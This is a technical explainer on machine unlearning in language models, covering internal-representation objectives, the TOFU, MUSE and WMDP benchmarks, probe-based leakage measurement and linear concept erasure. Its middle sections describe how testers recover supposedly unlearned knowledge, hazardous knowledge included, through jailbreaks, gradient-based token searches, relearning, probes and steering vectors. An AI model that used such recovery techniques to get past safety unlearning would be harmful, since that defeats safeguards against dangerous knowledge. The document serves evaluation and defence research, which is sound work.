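# Unlearning objectives defined by a language model's internal representations

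## Why forgetting is defined inside the model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that some of its training data no longer affects it. For language models, the demand comes from privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their data deleted, from authors who object to models that reproduce their books, and from developers who worry about models that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the data would remove its effect, but this costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for ways to edit the existing model. Most of their methods penalize the model for producing the unwanted text as output. A smaller family of methods sets its goal inside the model, in the vectors that the model computes on the way to an output or in the components that compute them.

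### The two data sets and the loss

The forget set is the data whose knowledge the developer wants gone. The retain set is the data on which the model must keep its behavior. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the goal in its strict form: the edited model should behave like a retrained model, which saw only the retain set. Nearly all methods turn this into a single training loss over the model's weights $\theta$:

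$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

The forget term $\mathcal{L}_f$ is low when the model has forgotten the forget set, the retain term $\mathcal{L}_r$ is low when the model has kept its performance on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Without the retain term, the problem is trivial, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has, in a sense, forgotten perfectly.

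Not everyone accepts the retrained model as the standard. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, one of the earliest works on unlearning in large language models, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) collected examples of harmful answers that need not have come from the training corpus. They wanted outputs as far from those examples as possible, and gibberish was acceptable. "Forgotten" can therefore mean that the model is indistinguishable from one that never learned the material, or only that it can no longer produce that material. A model that emits gibberish about a subject meets only the second definition, because it does not resemble a model that never read about that subject.

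### From tokens to scores

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which represent each token as a long vector of numbers and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a model used in many unlearning experiments, has 32 layers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, transforms each vector separately. The vector a layer produces for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer.

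After the last layer, a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary turns the hidden state $R$ into scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$V = WR + b, \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Output-level objectives use only these probabilities. The oldest, gradient ascent, raises the prediction loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on its data. This means minimizing $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives answer $y$ after prompt $x$. This quantity has no lower bound, so training keeps lowering it after the model has stopped giving the answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon collapsed.

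Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), starts from a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers and keeps only the worse one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the probability the model now gives the unwanted answer divided by the probability the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent times a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the unwanted answer becomes improbable, so the model deteriorates much more slowly than under gradient ascent.

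### What the output does not show

The loss on the forget set can be misleading even as a measure of the model's output. When Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the loss on harmful examples had risen to about 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it replied to such prompts with blank space.

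The right tokens can become improbable while earlier layers still compute the answer. Suppose the hidden state encodes the answer along some direction $v$, and the final matrix $W$ maps that direction to the same score for every token, so that $Wv = \lambda\mathbf{1}$. Moving the hidden state a distance $c$ along $v$ then adds $c\lambda$ to every score. Softmax cancels a constant that all scores share, so the probabilities do not change. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on this construction. Because the final matrix hides this direction, a developer can reduce the leakage at the output to zero and leave the hidden states as informative as before.

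This argument shows that the gap can exist, but not that training produces it. The evidence for that comes from experiments with probes, which are small models trained to predict something from hidden states. One example uses the question of what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. After NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, while a probe on one of its last layers still produced 2005. The probe could have gotten a single year right by luck, but measurements over whole test sets support the same conclusion.

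Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) name three depths of forgetting in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. Under behavioral suppression, the model no longer produces the material when prompted in ordinary ways. Representation-level attenuation weakens the material's trace in the hidden states. True forgetting makes the model equivalent, in both its behavior and its internals, to one that never had the data. They conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

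### Three kinds of internal objective

One standard test set includes a question about the main genre of Carmen Montenegro, an invented novelist. The answer is historical fiction. Suppose a model has learned this fact and a developer wants to remove it.

One option is to train a probe to read "historical fiction" from the hidden states that the model computes for questions about Montenegro, and then change the model until the probe does no better than guessing. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with probes on several layers at once, in a method called PARS. If the developer tests only linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, a more powerful probe may still find the genre.

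Another option is to match an ignorant state. The developer works out what the hidden states would be in a model that never read about Montenegro and trains the model to reproduce them. For an invented author such a model is easy to come by, because the developer can train a second copy without her. For knowledge of pathogens, scattered over the whole training corpus, no such copy exists and the developer needs a substitute. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, at first built one out of prompts. They ran the original model on "You are a novice at" some topic and on "You are an expert at" the same topic, subtracted the expert's hidden state from the novice's, and called the difference $h_{\text{control}}$. Their forget term then trained the model's hidden states on hazardous text toward a shifted copy of the original ones:

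$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| M_{\text{updated}}(x) - \big(M_{\text{frozen}}(x) + c\, h_{\text{control}}\big)\big\|_2^2$$

$M_{\text{frozen}}(x)$ and $M_{\text{updated}}(x)$ are the hidden states of the original and the edited model at one chosen layer, and $c$ sets the size of the shift. Whether the result counts as ignorance depends on the target. The edited model does not resemble one that never learned the subject if its new states are ones such a model would not produce.

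The developer can also change only the parts of the model responsible for the fact. The developer first searches for the components that bring up "historical fiction" when a question mentions Montenegro. If these turn out to be the MLP blocks of a few layers, training alters only those blocks, possibly with an ordinary output-level loss such as gradient ascent. The method is internal because of localization, which means choosing the components to change based on evidence about what they do. Li and colleagues updated only three layers, but this was not localization, because they did so to save memory after finding that three layers were enough. Localization is meant to remove the fact at its source and leave everything else intact, which requires that the fact have a source. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it does, arguing that knowledge in these models is spread over many shared parameters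 and can be isolated only approximately at scale.

### The test beds

Montenegro is a fictional author from TOFU, a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built so that they would control exactly what a model had seen. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. The researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. They can also fine-tune a retain model on everything except the removed authors, which serves as the standard for successful unlearning. For each question they compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers (such as "romance") divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one, adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retain model's, and its p-value is the "forget quality". Above 0.05, the test finds no significant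 difference between the two. TOFU thus has no fixed chance level. On ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 before it was trained on any of the authors and 0.98 after fine-tuning.

MUSE uses real text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, took BBC news articles published after August 2023 for one corpus and the Harry Potter novels for the other, with a fan wiki about the novels as retain set. They score models on six criteria, among them whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider could tell that the text was ever in the training data. The reference is again a model that never saw the forget set, and its scores are far from zero:

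| Test on the forget set (word overlap, 0–100) | Before unlearning | Never saw the forget set | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim continuation | 58.4 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| News, questions | 63.9 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| Books, verbatim continuation | 99.8 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Books, questions | 59.4 | 28.9 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the last column are a sign of damage, because gradient ascent without a retain term also scored zero on questions about the retain set in both corpora. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that MUSE does not check whether information can be probed from intermediate activations, which is the gap that internal objectives are meant to close.

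WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge with expert-written multiple-choice questions. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Ordinary pretrained models already have this knowledge, so researchers don't have to train it into them first. The questions are not used in training. Li and colleagues used related papers and documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does the same. Researchers use MMLU, a separate general-knowledge exam, to check what else the model has lost.

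With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% on the biology questions for four recent models that had undergone no unlearning. A model that has lost the hazardous knowledge can still score above 25%, because some questions test harmless knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) puts 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions in that category, and estimates that Gemma 2 9B would score about 30% if it kept the harmless knowledge and guessed at the rest. Picking the longest option may also raise scores. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that, among 21 cybersecurity questions on which an attack raised accuracy, the correct option was the longest one 52% of the time. That is a small sample, but it means that a score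 in the low thirties does not by itself prove leftover knowledge. A score of 25% does not prove ignorance either. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that failing a four-way question only requires scrambling the ranking of a few tokens at one position, so they rewrote the biology questions to call for free-form answers.

### How testers try to get the knowledge back

A recovery test tries to extract what an unlearned model should have lost. These tests differ in how much access to the model they assume.

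Some tests require only the ability to prompt the model. The tester rephrases the question, wraps it in a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions), or uses a program to search for a string of tokens that brings out the answer. Shankar and colleagues count such automated searches as black-box attacks, meaning that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. That label is too loose for the best-known of these searches, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, because it uses gradients. Li and colleagues ran it for 2,500 gradient steps on their unlearned model, and doing so requires the model's weights or a close substitute.

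Probing doesn't change the model, but it requires the hidden states, and so in practice a copy of the model. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of the WMDP questions to choose among the four answer options, then tested it on the other half. Reisizadeh and colleagues use generative probes, which produce free-form answers from a single layer's hidden states.

Relearning requires the ability to change the weights, which a tester has if the developer has published them or a provider sells fine-tuning as a service. The tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and then asks about the rest. For Montenegro, the tester could train the model for a few steps on other forgotten authors and then ask about her genre. If the model answers "historical fiction", that answer cannot have come from the fine-tuning data.

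How much this matters to a developer depends on who can access the model. Shankar and colleagues argue that behavioral suppression is an adequate defense against someone trying to show that a hosted model recites a copyrighted book, but that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting. On that view, internal objectives matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can probe or fine-tune. Shankar and colleagues also find that most published evaluations assume black-box access and do not adapt to the method under test. An adaptive tester who knows that a developer trained against a linear probe at layer 20 would try a stronger probe or a different layer.

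## How knowledge that the output hides is read from hidden states

Anyone with a copy of an unlearned model can extract its hidden states from any layer. In Llama 2 7B, each one is a list of 4,096 numbers, which people can't read directly. Researchers get answers from these numbers with a linear probe, the logit lens or a generative probe. These methods differ in how much training they require and how much of an answer they produce, so a low score means something different for each.

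Even in models that have not undergone unlearning, hidden states hold information that the output doesn't show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists what earlier researchers have read from hidden states with probes: the grammatical structure of sentences, facts about the world, and the right answers to questions that a model had answered wrongly. A gap between hidden states and output therefore doesn't prove that unlearning failed. To prove that, a tester has to show that the hidden states hold something that a model never trained on the data to be forgotten would lack.

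### The linear probe

Li and colleagues trained one linear probe per layer on half of the WMDP questions. Each probe takes the hidden state at its layer, computes one weighted sum of its 4,096 numbers for each of the letters A to D, and picks the letter with the highest sum. On models unlearned with the novice direction, the probes scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on the other half of the questions.

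Such a score shows that no weighted sum fitted to those examples separates the letters, but the model may still have the knowledge. The probe trains on about 640 examples, half of the biology questions. That is far fewer than the 4,096 weights behind each letter, so the probe can fit its training half perfectly and still fail on the test half. It can also fail because of the multiple-choice format. To get the letter right, the hidden state must already reflect a comparison of the four options, and a model might know the fact without having made that comparison at the layer being probed.

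*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model behavior, probes hidden states without using answer letters. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, runs the model on the question with each answer, and takes the last token's hidden state at every layer. The probe is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The study chooses the best layer on a separate development set because, with several dozen layers, the best one on the test set might have scored well by chance. It then reports the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers in the test set.

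A linear probe can also ask whether a text belonged to the forget set at all. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained one such probe on each layer of models unlearned on TOFU and MUSE. After every major unlearning algorithm they tried, the probes could still pick out forget-set texts in a held-out test set. To connect this to information theory, they cite Fano's inequality, which relates a classifier's error rate to the information in its input. The version they print is empty for a yes-or-no label, because its lower bound on the error never rises above zero. A sharper version for two labels does support their conclusion:

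$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - H_b(p)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $Z$ is the hidden state, $p$ is the probe's error rate, and $H_b(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. $I(Y;Z)$ is the mutual information between $Y$ and $Z$, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If half the texts are forget-set members and the probe is wrong 10% of the time, the hidden state carries at least $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits of information about membership.

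That information may not be leftover knowledge. Each TOFU question is about one invented author and may name that author. A probe trained on some questions about Carmen Montenegro can learn to recognize her name in other questions, and even a model that was never trained on text about her has to represent her name to process the question.

Goel and colleagues add a comparison with the model before unlearning. They split the information that the original hidden states $B$ hold about membership into a part that only $B$ has, which they call unlearned knowledge, and a part that the unlearned model's states $U$ share, which they call residual knowledge:

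$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}$$

They estimate the shared part by training two logistic regressions, one on each model's last hidden layer, under the constraint that their predictions agree. In their experiments, the estimate correlated with how easily known attacks could reconstruct the forgotten data. The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is a warning. Because the regressions may have missed something, a value near zero is weaker evidence of forgetting than the certificate they suggest it could be.

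### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. The tester takes the hidden state from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final rescaling step and output matrix $W$. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "historical" ranks near the top at layer 20 when the question is about Montenegro's genre, that layer already holds the answer in a form that $W$ can decode.

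The lens requires no training, so it cannot have learned the answer from the test data, and a high score is unusually clean evidence that the hidden states still encode the fact. A low score is weak evidence of forgetting. Training only requires the last layer to work with $W$, so a middle layer may encode a fact in directions that $W$ cannot read until later layers convert them. At every layer, the lens also misses any information in directions that $W$ ignores.

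### The generative probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues start from the logit lens and train it. At each layer they copy the unlearned model's output matrix and then adjust the copy so that it predicts the answers to forget-set questions from that layer's hidden states:

$$\min_{W^{(\ell)}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[-\sum_t \log P_{W^{(\ell)}}\big(a_t \mid R^{(\ell)}(q, a_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$R^{(\ell)}(q, a_{<t})$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ after the model has read question $q$ and the tokens of answer $a$ before position $t$. The loss counts only the answer's tokens. At test time, the probe generates its answer one token at a time, so it can produce "historical fiction" without being given answer options.

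Reisizadeh and colleagues call this a strictly stronger measure of leakage than a probe that classifies. But at each step this probe is still linear, a matrix applied to one hidden state, with the whole vocabulary as its labels. Its advantage is that each training answer supplies several tokens to learn from instead of one letter, and that the probe reads the hidden states again after every word of the answer. A low score shows that this matrix, trained on these answers, could not write out the knowledge, but a probe with several layers of its own might still do so. The score also means less if the model was trained against such probes, as in the same researchers' unlearning method, PARS.

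### A theorem on suppression and erasure

Section 1 described a direction $v$ that the output matrix maps to the same score for every token. Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this into a theorem about how far the information in the hidden state and the information in the output can drift apart. Let $S$ be the sensitive content of the right response, $C$ the prompt and the answer so far, $R$ the hidden state after the last layer, and $Z$ the next token. For any direction $v$ of length 1, one can write

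$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

where $r_0$ is the average hidden state, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ (relative to $r_0$) for responses with content $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining scatter along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. Knowledge of $S$ shows up as a shift $\mu_S$ under the noise $\zeta$.

They call $v$ $\varepsilon$-insensitive if there is a constant $\lambda$ such that every entry of $Wv$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda$. The theorem assumes that $\zeta$ follows a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$ and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of $C$ and $S$. Then:

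$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\Big(1 + \frac{\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, a measure of spread that equals the variance when $\mu_S$ is normally distributed.

The proof of the lower bound uses only the position of $R$ along $v$, since discarding the rest of $R$ cannot add information. That position is a signal plus normally distributed noise, so the standard bound for such a channel applies. The proof of the upper bound compares two contents $s$ and $s'$, whose scores differ by $(\mu_s - \mu_{s'})Wv$. Softmax cancels the part of this difference that is the same for every token, and what remains is at most $\varepsilon|\mu_s - \mu_{s'}|$ for any token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2(\mu_s - \mu_{s'})^2/2$,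 and averaging this over all pairs of contents gives the variance in the upper bound.

When $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\mathsf{N}(\mu_S) = 3\tau^2$, the upper bound is zero, so the output carries no information about $S$. The lower bound is $\tfrac12 \ln 4 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ natural units, or 1 bit, which is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. If the matrix is only nearly blind, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and $\mu_S$ is normal with $\tau = 1$, the output can carry at most $0.01 \times 3 = 0.03$ natural units, or about 0.04 bits.

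The assumptions do not quite fit a real model. An ordinary network computes $R$ from $C$ without randomness, so $C$ and $S$ together determine $\zeta$, which therefore cannot be independent of them unless it is always zero. The fix is to require only that the noise be independent of $S$, and to measure the output's information across all prompts, as the first bound does for the hidden state. The same proof then gives $I(S;Z) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$.

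A second difficulty is that the lower bound is zero when $S$ takes only separate values, such as one of ten genres, because the entropy power of such a quantity is zero. The hidden state may still reveal the genre if the ten positions lie far apart compared with $\tau$, but the theorem doesn't quantify how much it reveals. The independence of $\xi$ also means that only $v$ carries the content. If other directions carry it too, the output may reveal it.

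The theorem concerns only the last hidden state and the matrix after it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* gives evidence that unlearning acts there in networks that end in a classifier. Many leading methods appear to work mainly by misaligning the last layer's features with the classifier, and a simple linear probe on those features recovers nearly the original accuracy. In language models the change may spread over more layers. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into four more languages and compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers, where the languages share a representation, stayed largely intact, while the later layers changed. A method that reads only the end of the network would miss knowledge that those later layers overwrite.

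### Probing every layer of unlearned models

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate generative probe on each layer of models that had undergone unlearning on three benchmarks. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget questions until it stopped improving, then tested it on the other 20%.

| Benchmark | Model | Forget data | Unlearning methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 400 questions about 20 authors | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Does the answer entail the true one? |
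| MUSE News | Llama 2 7B | 100 article passages and 100 questions | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Word overlap |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr 7B | Multiple-choice questions rewritten for free-form answers | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Grade from 1 to 4 by a language model |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a simplified NPO. SAM combines NPO with a training technique meant to resist relearning. SURE is meant to keep knowledge from returning when someone rounds the weights to save memory. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes hidden states on hazardous text toward a random vector. It replaced the novice direction in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*.

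On TOFU, models unlearned with almost all the methods leaked more from the hidden states of intermediate layers than from the output. Their outputs had not changed much. The original model scored 26.7 on the entailment test, and the unlearned models still scored between 15.6 (SimNPO) and 18.6 (NPO).

On MUSE News, the probes recovered a good deal of verbatim article text from several layers. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe verbatim leakage at the output as near zero for all methods, but in their results it is near zero only for NPO (0.3), SURE (0.0) and SAM (0.0), while SimNPO scored 13.9 and GradDiff 22.5. On the news questions, the probes in the final layers scored higher than the output for every method. However, unlearning had not fully removed this knowledge from the outputs, which scored between 38.7 and 53.4, compared with about 33 for a model that never saw the articles. The test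 split also has 20 questions, so a single question can move the score by five points.

The measurement methods differ most on WMDP. RMU looked best on the multiple-choice test, with 31.2% accuracy against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and it also held up under linear probes at every layer. But the generative probe recovered substantially more hazardous content from it than its multiple-choice score suggested. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored close to the bottom of the scale at the output, yet the probes also recovered considerable hazardous content from their hidden states.

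The forum post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* offers a possible explanation for RMU's result. Its tests indicate that RMU mostly works by adding a lot of noise to the hidden states when the text is hazardous. Removing the noise made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, though not all of it. Such noise could defeat a probe trained on 640 letters, while a probe trained on every token of about 1,000 answers has a better chance of learning to ignore it. The language-model grader complicates the comparison because it gives partial credit, and a probe that has learned to write plausible biology might earn some of that credit without knowing the answer.

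### What the probe itself may add

A generative probe for Llama 2 7B has 32,000 rows of 4,096 weights, about 131 million in all, but on MUSE News it trains on just 80 questions. It could memorize the answers to those questions. Testing it on held-out questions keeps memorized answers from raising its score.

The split does not stop the probe from learning about the subject in general. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. The invented biographies evidently follow patterns that carry over from one author to the next. A probe could learn the same patterns, although training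 it changes only one matrix rather than the whole model. The risk is greater if questions about one author fall on both sides of the split, because a training question about the plot of Montenegro's novels may reveal her genre.

The result can also depend on the question format. Feng and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that would restore an unlearned model's biology knowledge. With that string, the model answered 53.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly when scored by the probabilities of the four answer letters, and 26.3% when scored by the text it wrote. Someone using only the letter probabilities would have concluded that most of the knowledge had returned.

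Researchers who use probes for other purposes have developed controls that apply here. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language model pretraining, compares its probes with four controls, each of which rules out one explanation for the results. One control probe is given the untrained model's hidden states, another is trained on shuffled labels, a third is given only which tokens the prompt contains, and a fourth is given random numbers in place of hidden states. The token-only control would show whether Goel and colleagues' membership probes rely on names. Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose work *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarizes, gave each word a random label and measured how well a probe could learn these labels. They called the difference between the probe's scores on the real and random tasks selectivity. Many researchers have used such results to argue for simple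 probes, but this preference is disputed. Unlearning research has a good reason to use strong probes, since attackers who have the weights will not limit themselves to linear classifiers.

The text of the answers can also mislead. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), when models write their own answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes on hidden states at telling right answers from wrong. *LUMOS* draws its wrong answers from the model's own output where it can, so its recipe needs to be checked against such a baseline. To remove clues from the text, the 2026 paper built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and a candidate answer states where it ends up. Nothing in the candidate alone shows whether it is right, and a control given only the candidate scored 0.50, exactly chance. On short paths, the probe scored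 0.70 and the model's output 0.59. On long paths, which the model could not track silently, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54, so the probe found little when the model had computed little.

For unlearning, the most informative control is a model that never saw the forget set. The tester trains the same probe, on the same split, on that model's hidden states, and counts as leftover knowledge only the amount by which the probe scores higher on the unlearned model. On TOFU, the retain model can serve as this control. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls comparison with a retrained model the gold standard. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare their probes with the model's output and with the original model, but report no probe on a model that never saw the data. Their results show that a trained probe can recover more from the hidden states than a reader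 can from the output, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from memory of the forget set. No such control model exists for WMDP, so testers have to rely on the other controls.

Xiang and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge without training a probe on the answers. They computed the average shift in hidden states between a model before and after unlearning, derived a single vector from it, and added that vector to the unlearned model as it ran. This recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B. Computing the vector requires the model from before unlearning, which an outside attacker would usually lack. A single vector used for every question cannot store enough information to supply the answers, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the unlearned model.

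## Removing what a linear classifier can read

One linear probe can fail where another would succeed, so a stricter goal is to change the hidden states so that no linear classifier can read the unwanted information from them. The methods that achieve this come mostly from research on fairness and interpretability, where people want to remove a concept such as gender from a model's vectors and keep everything else.

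### What linear guardedness requires

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal in terms of a hidden state $X$ and a label $Z$ to hide, such as the genre of the author a question mentions. A linear predictor computes $b + MX$ for some vector $b$ and matrix $M$. A constant predictor ignores $X$. For example, if 70% of the authors write romance, it might give romance a 70% chance every time. The hidden states linearly guard the label if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Cross-entropy and squared error, the usual losses for training probes, are both convex.

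Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state. Equal averages in turn mean zero covariance between hidden state and label. To see why, let $Z_j$ be 1 for members of class $j$ and 0 for everyone else. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

and the left side is zero for every coordinate $i$ only if the mean of class $j$ equals the overall mean.

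If the class means are equal, a linear predictor does no better under a convex loss than a constant predictor that always outputs the linear predictor's prediction at the shared mean. The linear predictor's average prediction over each class is its prediction at that mean, and by Jensen's inequality, its average loss over the class is at least the loss at its average prediction.

For the other direction, we use cross-entropy loss and start from the best constant predictor, which has $M = 0$ and outputs the class frequencies. At this point, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to row $j$ of $M$ is $P(Z=j)(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=j])$. If any class mean differs from the overall mean, this derivative is not zero for that class, so a small change to $M$ lowers the loss and the constant predictor is not the best linear one.

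A claim about infinitely many classifiers thus reduces to a check on averages. If a map replaces $x$ with $Px + b$, the covariance with the label becomes $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of covariances above, so the map guards the label exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$.

### From repeated projections to a closed form

In a simple example, hidden states have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and belong to two equally likely classes with means $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. Only the mean of $x_1$ differs between the classes, but the best linear classifier uses the sign of $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, because some of the noise in $x_1$ also appears in $x_2$ and can be subtracted. If both classes follow normal distributions, this classifier is right 88% of the time.

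*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier, projects the hidden states onto its null space (the vectors its weights map to zero), trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing the majority class. In the example, the first round deletes the direction $(1, -0.5)$ and keeps only the position along $(0.5, 1)$. The class means still differ along that direction, and a new classifier is right 65% of the time. A second round deletes that direction too, which maps every hidden state to zero. On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%.

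INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary because it deletes the direction that the classifier uses, whereas guardedness depends on the direction along which the class means differ. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves for linear regression that these directions are generally different. Belrose and colleagues tested INLP on BERT, an older language model, with 18 part-of-speech tags as the label. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method removed 17 dimensions. INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, which would suggest that the model relies on part of speech there, but their method did the most damage at layer 11.

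With two classes, it is enough to project out the direction that joins the class means. In the example, this sets $x_1$ to zero. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that this single projection hides gender in word vectors from a linear classifier about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes fewer of the words' nearest neighbors.

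The 2022 paper by Ravfogel and colleagues treats erasure as a game between a classifier with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that may remove $k$ dimensions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\;\sum_{n} \ell\big(z_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, and $g^{-1}$ turns its score into a prediction, such as a probability. For linear regression, the game's exact solution is to delete the one direction given by the covariance between the hidden states and the label. The loss then equals the variance of the label, as it would for a constant guess. For classification they found no such formula. That case is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the set $\mathcal{P}_k$ is not convex. Their method, R-LACE, therefore lets $P$ range over all such averages, alternates gradient steps on $\theta$ and $P$,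 and moves $P$ back into the enlarged set after each step.

All of these methods drop each hidden state perpendicularly onto the space that remains. But the condition $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ only fixes what $P$ deletes and leaves open where the rest of the vector lands. Belrose and colleagues use that freedom to minimize the expected squared change $\mathbb{E}\|PX + b - X\|^2$. The solution, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), has a closed form:

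$$r(x) = x - A^{+} Q A\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad A = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$$

- $x - \mathbb{E}[X]$ centers the hidden state.
- $A$ whitens it, which means that its coordinates become uncorrelated and have variance 1. $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and the superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists.
- $Q = (A\Sigma_{XZ})(A\Sigma_{XZ})^{+}$ keeps only the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the label.
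- $A^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$.

For two classes, with $u$ the difference between their means, this simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{u^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{u^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} u}\; u$$

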